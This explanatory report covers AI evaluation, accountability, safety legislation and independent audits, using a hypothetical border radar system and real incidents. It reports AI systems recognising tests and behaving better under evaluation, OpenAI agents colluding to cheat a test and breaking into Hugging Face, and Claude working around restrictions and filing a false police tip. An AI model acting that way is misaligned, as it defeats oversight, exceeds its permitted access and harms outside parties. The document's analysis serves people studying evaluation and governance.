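
The last assumption is that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. The aircraft classifier probably does, provided the recordings reach it in the same form as live radar. The general-purpose model that writes the officer's summaries may behave differently. Such models have learned from much text about AI testing, and some can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

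In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They gave the models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked how likely each one was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92.

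Developers also check whether models mention being tested without being asked about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report on testing published with the model in September 2025, reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated set of tests. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent the idea of a test. In some cases the model misbehaved more often afterwards, which suggests that recognising tests had made its results look better.

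Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found something similar with OpenAI that month. The two trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested, and the researchers could not say how much.

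By February 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that an early version showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a group of experts, also warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

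These findings are hard to compare because they depend on the model, the tests and what the researchers counted as awareness. Counting the suspicions expressed in a model's output also misses any that do not appear there.

Suppose the summary-writing model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,700 of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 300 are evidence of how it will behave in the control room. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Even that is optimistic, since the 300 tests it did not recognise may be unlike the situations it will meet in use. In practice, nobody knows how many tests it recognised. Running another 30,000 of the same kind would not help, because it could recognise those too.

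Recognising a test does no harm if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. A model that wrongly suspects a test during real use may also behave well there. A clean test result could therefore come from a safe model or a dangerous one, and telling them apart requires other kinds of evidence.

### What other evidence can add

Researchers can look inside the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Engineers who examined the classifier this way might find that it identifies airliners mainly by their steady speed, and so predict that it will misjudge one circling in a storm. But researchers understand only part of what happens inside large models. Finding a dangerous pattern gives them a reason to worry, but if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong place, and they can't turn the result into a failure rate.

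Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program has some limited property. They might prove that launch software never transmits an order without codes from two officers. Such a proof covers every possible input, which no number of tests can do. However, Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. For example, one officer might lend the other a code. Nobody could prove in this way that the classifier recognises every airliner, because nobody has a formal description of how every airliner looks on radar in the rain. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

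It is much simpler to check whether the model in the control room is the one that the laboratory tested. The laboratory can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single setting. The ministry computes the hash of its own copy and compares the two. A match shows that the files are identical, but not that the model is good or that nobody has changed the flag threshold or the radar, which are outside the file. The check also fails if someone hashes the approved file while the control room runs another. The ministry therefore has to be able to inspect the running system, which state B cannot do.

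Monitoring the system in use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, because the aircraft are real, but by then people are already exposed to the failures. Monitoring also reveals false alarms better than misses. Officers who check every flag against the raw radar will discover many of the false ones, but a missed bomber produces no flag to check. The ministry could look for misses by sending its own aircraft towards the border unannounced, flying as it thinks an attacker would.

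Incident records help explain why a system fails. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo did seem to have made a mistake, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. One Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. A pickup truck later crashed off the road after another car tried to get around the Waymo. Engineers can act on a pattern like this, which a crash rate would not reveal.

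Incidents alone cannot show how safe a system is. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish how many driverless miles they drive. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and then about a quarter of the reported crashes for reasons such as the automation being off. According to Understanding AI, Tesla blacks out the parts of its reports that describe what happened. State A would probably be even more secretive about a military system.

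Combining different kinds of evidence may not produce near certainty. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a good development record followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more. Their calculation concerns extreme reliability, though, and the border system's claim of 1 in 10,000 is modest by comparison. For that system, a matching hash or a month of monitoring may be valuable because it removes a specific doubt that replaying more tracks would not.

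When the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that people could refuse to deploy the system, or openly accept a less demanding requirement at first and treat this as a political decision about risk. State A could begin by using flags only as a prompt to check the raw radar, so that a false flag would waste a few seconds. After a year of live traffic, it would have better grounds for deciding whether it should ever send up fighters in response to a flag. The passengers on state B's airliners would share the risk of that decision without having any part in it.

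## Who answers for an AI system, to whom and with what consequences

Suppose that in June state A's system flags the new regional jet as a bomber, an officer confirms the flag, and a missile brings the jet down with 70 people on board. The company's emails show that its engineer had known about the fault since May. The emails give the ministry and the passengers' families strong evidence, but neither has a remedy unless someone can make the company and the ministry explain themselves, pay compensation or change the system.

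### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined career, though a body other than the forum may impose them. An audit office, for instance, can expose waste but usually leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

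Transparency alone is not accountability. A company that publishes its test results gives a forum evidence to assess, but perhaps no forum will examine it. If the company answers a ministry's questions but can face no consequences for answering badly, Bovens would call that a non-committal provision of information. He requires only that punishment be possible, since a forum may also conclude that the company did well.

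Responsibility has several meanings, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) distinguishes three of them. The classifier is causally responsible for the jet's destruction because it contributed to the loss. The engineer has a role responsibility to watch for faults. A person is morally responsible if they are a proper target for blame or praise. Liability is legal and can exist without blame. For example, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and can make a producer pay for a defect even if its staff were careful. But liability does little for the families if no court will hear their case.

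People also use "accountable" as praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. Assured reliance depends on the mechanism, because outsiders can check whether a forum exists and what it can do. The mechanism also affects behaviour before anything goes wrong. If the company expects to explain in court why it kept quiet about the jet, it has a reason to tell the ministry in May.

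### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. In outline, the argument in *The responsibility gap* is:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it has learned, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
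3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine cannot take the blame either, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues that machines that learn can leave a gap in responsibility that ordinary machines do not. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are at fault, and if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But suppose a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may have proved that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but it could not have foreseen this failure. Matthias says that statistics about such a machine do not settle who is responsible for an error. He thinks society cannot give these machines up, so it must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

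Lauwaert and Oimann reject the claim that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist has no control over the car, but is responsible because they knew of the risk before setting off. Likewise, an army officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians. On this view, the statistics that Matthias sets aside are important, because a minister who approves a system expected to raise three false flags every six months knows what kind of accident to expect, though not when.

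Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The regional jet is not such a case, because the airlines had announced it. They are less convincing when they call the user the most obvious culprit and count the occupant of a self-driving car as a user. By their own standard, responsibility depends on knowledge, and the manufacturer knows far more than the occupant about how the car fails.

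Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that, like the lift, learn while in use. The border classifier does not change between updates, so the company can test it in advance and run the jet's radar track through it again afterwards.

Banks and governments answer for their conduct through records, and Bryson's comparison with them suggests a more practical reply. Bryson wants software developers to log who changed the code, when and why, which data and software libraries they used, and how they tested and monitored the result. These records would show who released version 4.2 without any recordings of the new jet, and that person can answer for the decision, though the records would not explain every flag.

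Some of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as one thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. For example, a minister can still explain a decision to parliament even if nobody deserves punishment for it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace part of the dispute to an older question about how much responsibility has to do with attitudes such as resentment.

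Lauwaert and Oimann add that a gap might be tolerable, since engineers can repair a fault even if nobody is punished, and a funeral can honour the dead. State B would probably not be satisfied with either, because it cannot see whether state A has repaired the system and would want an explanation before letting its airliners fly near the border again.

A more common difficulty is that too many people are responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company traced this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. In such cases a forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or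 each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks judging each person separately is the fairest method, but it requires someone to work out who did what.

### Blaming the nearest operator

People often blame whoever was closest to an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

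Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The pilots also couldn't feel through their controls what the other was doing. Regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

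In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police had concluded that she was streaming a television programme at the time, so she was partly to blame, but no one else faced criminal charges.

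Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish points out that the press learned of these accidents only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault. Crumple zones are more likely straight after a well-publicised accident, and when the operator had some sign of trouble but was badly placed to respond.

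The officer who confirmed the flag on the jet is in that position. News of the crash spreads worldwide within hours, and the officer's name is on the confirmation. State A can publicly blame human error, keep the system running, and spare the company and the minister.

Whether this is fair depends on what the officer could have known and done. If the officer had 20 seconds to decide, 40 flags an hour, and raw radar on which the jet looked just like a bomber, confirming the flag added little to the decision except the officer's name. But if the officer had two minutes and the next screen showed the jet's flight number, ignoring it was a serious fault. In either case, the company and the ministry would have to answer for their own faults. A forum could find out more by giving other trained officers the same screens and the same amount of time. If most of them also confirm the flag, the main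 fault lies in how the ministry designed the job.

### What makes a process enforceable

An inquiry like this needs a log of what appeared on each screen, which version and threshold the system was using, and how long the officer looked before confirming. Nobody with something to hide should be able to edit the log. The inquiry also needs the names of the people responsible for each decision. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Requiring a particular person to sign each release and each change of threshold would leave fewer decisions that nobody answers for.

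Logs do not help people who are unaware that an incident happened, so the company must be required to report incidents by a deadline. Employees also need protection, because an engineer who notices a problem may lose their career by reporting it to someone above their manager.

Penalties must be large enough to matter. Suppose a company gains G by hiding a fault, and there is a probability q that someone finds out and it has to pay a penalty F. If it considers only money, hiding the fault is profitable when

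G > qF.

With a gain of $10 million and a one in four chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter it.

### Duties in California, New York and the EU

Recent laws impose some of these duties on developers of frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also protects employees who work on the most severe risks if they report a serious danger. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

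| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
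| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small. In March 2026, New York cut its planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. It also adopted California's definition of a large developer as a company with annual revenue above $500 million. Even a company at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue.

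New York's and California's AI safety laws give victims little direct benefit. Victims cannot sue under New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators traded away liability provisions after industry lobbying.

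The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers.

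None of these laws would cover the border classifier. It is not a frontier model, and the EU's Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The ministry would have to set duties by contract, such as reporting within a day anything an engineer thinks could cause a false flag. State B is not a party to that contract, and no court has authority over both states.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an older and broader power, to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

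The FTC's power to act against deceptive claims fits assured reliance well because it applies to what companies tell the public. If a company promises to stop a model within 35 seconds and cannot, the promise may be deceptive. This also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It typically obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

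### The Cruise case

One case involving a driverless car has gone all the way from the accident to the final penalty. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

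Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had intended to rely on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator.

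California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars.

Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives in December. The next year, a state commission fined Cruise $112,500 and the federal regulator fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month, citing the cost and the competition.

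Cruise's three fines totalled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had invested more than $10 billion in the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and that happened three weeks after the crash, whereas the fines came eight to thirteen months after it. All three fines were for what Cruise had told or failed to tell officials, not for the crash itself.

The case also exposes a weakness in Bryson's reply to the responsibility gap, because records support accountability only if the forum can get them without relying on the actor's goodwill. The car had recorded what it did, and Cruise had the recording within a day, but the regulators depended on Cruise to show it to them.

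### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI let two outside organisations investigate after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They were Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Jackson and Ford (2026) recount in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 AI agents in separate test environments used a message board to cheat together on a test. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to get the answers. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the company missed this chance and later ones to discover what was going on.

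OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It also dated the behaviour to May and described the failure as one of alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Outsiders can compare the two reports, but Jackson and Ford find the limits of the outside investigation even more alarming than its findings. Forlini (2026) also notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

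METR and Redwood could judge OpenAI's conduct but had no power to punish it. Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. As a senator, Hawley can embarrass the company and propose laws, but he cannot fine it.

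Anthropic investigated unintended actions by its own model, Claude, and published the results on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken such actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

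The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That outside judgement covered only one incident, and for the other incidents the public depends mainly on Anthropic's own account. Unlike Cruise in 2023, Anthropic volunteered its account.

A legal deadline might not have shortened the delay much. The deadlines in California (15 days) and New York (72 hours) both start when a developer discovers an incident, so they do not limit the delay if the developer isn't looking for incidents. Developers therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report.

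No employee confirmed the attack or the false tip, so neither incident had an obvious operator to blame. But people at both companies had decided what the models could connect to. OpenAI had also seen a warning in May, and by the end of July Anthropic had disclosed that its tests could reach real systems. After those dates, neither company could reasonably borrow Matthias's argument and say that nobody was to blame because nobody could have predicted such actions.

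The main difference from the Cruise case is that Cruise needed a permit, so its regulator could take its cars off the road within weeks. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been mostly the companies' own choice. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, as would a House draft described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). Developers might therefore gain a stronger regulator in Washington and lose the ones in California and New York.

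## Independent audits as grounds for relying on an AI company

METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI after its models had broken into another company's systems, and could do so only because OpenAI gave them access. State A's ministry would rather know about the company behind its border system before anything goes wrong, so it could ask for an audit. In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check whether an organisation's claims are true and its practices meet a standard.

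The laboratory's good result for version 4.2 is no substitute, because it says little about how carefully the company will test version 4.3.

### Why a good system is weak evidence about its maker

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms that the abstraction error, judging the whole from one part, can take in an audit.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and takes it to represent the rest. A frontier developer also has research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so an auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products would have missed them. The border company might sell the ministry a second classifier, for radar trucks, that no laboratory has tested.

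Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but something around it changes. An engineer might connect a new tool, loosen a filter or send some requests to a different model. At the border, someone might lower the threshold for a flag.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose the classifier labels a track as a bomber with 60 per cent confidence, and the language model that writes the officer's summaries leaves out percentages to save space. Each might pass its own tests, but the officer reads only that a bomber is approaching. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

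The last error is securing only part of what needs protection. A company may protect its public service with passwords and monitoring but leave the servers that store its models exposed. Anyone who steals a model can then run it without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. The border company's weak point might be the server where it prepares updates. Good passwords in the control room would not stop state B's hackers from altering an update on that server.

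Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance. Evidence about governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. If the manager who signs test reports loses a bonus whenever a release is late, for example, the auditor has good reason to repeat the tests. But a favourable audit of the company would not replace laboratory testing of its products, because careful companies also release faulty products.

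### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems, even if one spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other spent a year reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves and what the auditor could have missed.

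| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Models' outputs, company statements, a few internal documents | Also training and computing records, safety cases, interviews across the company | Also the inside of every model, all training data, all relevant staff | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware samples, inspections at short notice |
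| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware | Wholly new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |
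| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Expected readiness, as of January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Cost should not be much of an obstacle to AAL-2, since a $1 million audit would be about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in California's law.

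Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so their field would benefit if more companies commissioned audits. But the scale limits what auditors can claim for their work. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

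### From finding mistakes to finding deception

An auditor who looks for mistakes can rely on samples. Suppose a company lists 200 AI systems, ten of which have a fault caused by carelessness, and the auditor examines 20 at random. The chance of picking at least one faulty system is about 66 per cent, or about 90 per cent if the auditor examines 40. But if the company leaves a dangerous system off the list, the auditor will not find it even by examining all 200.

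To detect deception, the auditor needs evidence that would reveal an incomplete list of projects. One method is compute accounting, which compares the work a company says its chips did with the work they could have done. If a company has 10,000 AI chips, they can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the listed projects used 6.5 million, the company has to explain the other 700,000, which is nearly 1,000 chips running all month. Those chips may have been idle or broken, or the company may have used them to train a model it left off the list.

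A determined company could also forge its logs or hide some of the chips. At AAL-3, auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would still refuse to rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", a standard they take from arms-control verification. Auditors at this level assume that the company has ample resources and will exploit any opportunity to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same claims, inspectors visit at short notice, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. They suggest that such audits may one day be necessary to verify cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China, and think governments would probably have to take part.

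State B is very sceptical, so an AAL-2 audit that state A commissioned could help A's ministry a great deal without reassuring B.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes reports that they received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact sensitive information.

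METR published its first assessment under these terms in November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment, which took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, benchmarks and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

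Readers cannot check most of the grounds for the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Otherwise, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

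How much companies redact seems to depend partly on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. Information about how fast a company is improving its models, and by what means, is more useful to its competitors than information about this risk.

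The November assessment also shows what an outsider with access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's own estimate, so a check that looked only for false statements might have passed it.

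On the scale of assurance levels, METR's access and the length of its visit resemble AAL-2, but it examined one question rather than Anthropic's safety practices in general. Brundage and colleagues had counted METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR used to be more reluctant to call its work auditing, and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

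### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, set out its terms unusually clearly in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released.

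With this last restriction, the contract comes close to requiring portfolio blindness, at least for the public. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report and can compare the internal model with the released ones.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, tests and documents | No set terms |
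| Right to publish | Yes, without a veto | Yes, but only about released models | Board committee receives reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | No set terms |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of AI models | None, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | The company hires the auditor |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six would spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. The plan covered training, testing and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called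 this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Both sides may sincerely believe their account, since a phrase such as "scoped access" can be read in different ways. But OpenAI decides what the phrase means in practice. Apollo can respond only by telling the public about the limits, a right it secured in advance.

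Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes AI safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2 because it covers one part of the company's work for a few weeks. Apollo's could go further if OpenAI grants the access Apollo expected.

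### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

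Each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day, according to the text reproduced in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

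The auditors will therefore start work a month before the companies need to have minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure the controls against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define what qualifications or independence auditors need, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. An AAL-1 audit of a single product by a firm that had helped design its safeguards might satisfy the accord.

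### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

Companies commonly choose and pay their own auditors. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed that this arrangement can fail badly when an auditor depends on a few large clients, but a scandal cannot show how the same auditor would have behaved under different rules. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how different rules affect auditors' behaviour in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

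The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors. For two years, researchers changed the rules for 233 plants chosen at random from a group of 473. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other 240 plants continued as before.

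Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants audited under these rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters improved. The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the character of the auditors.

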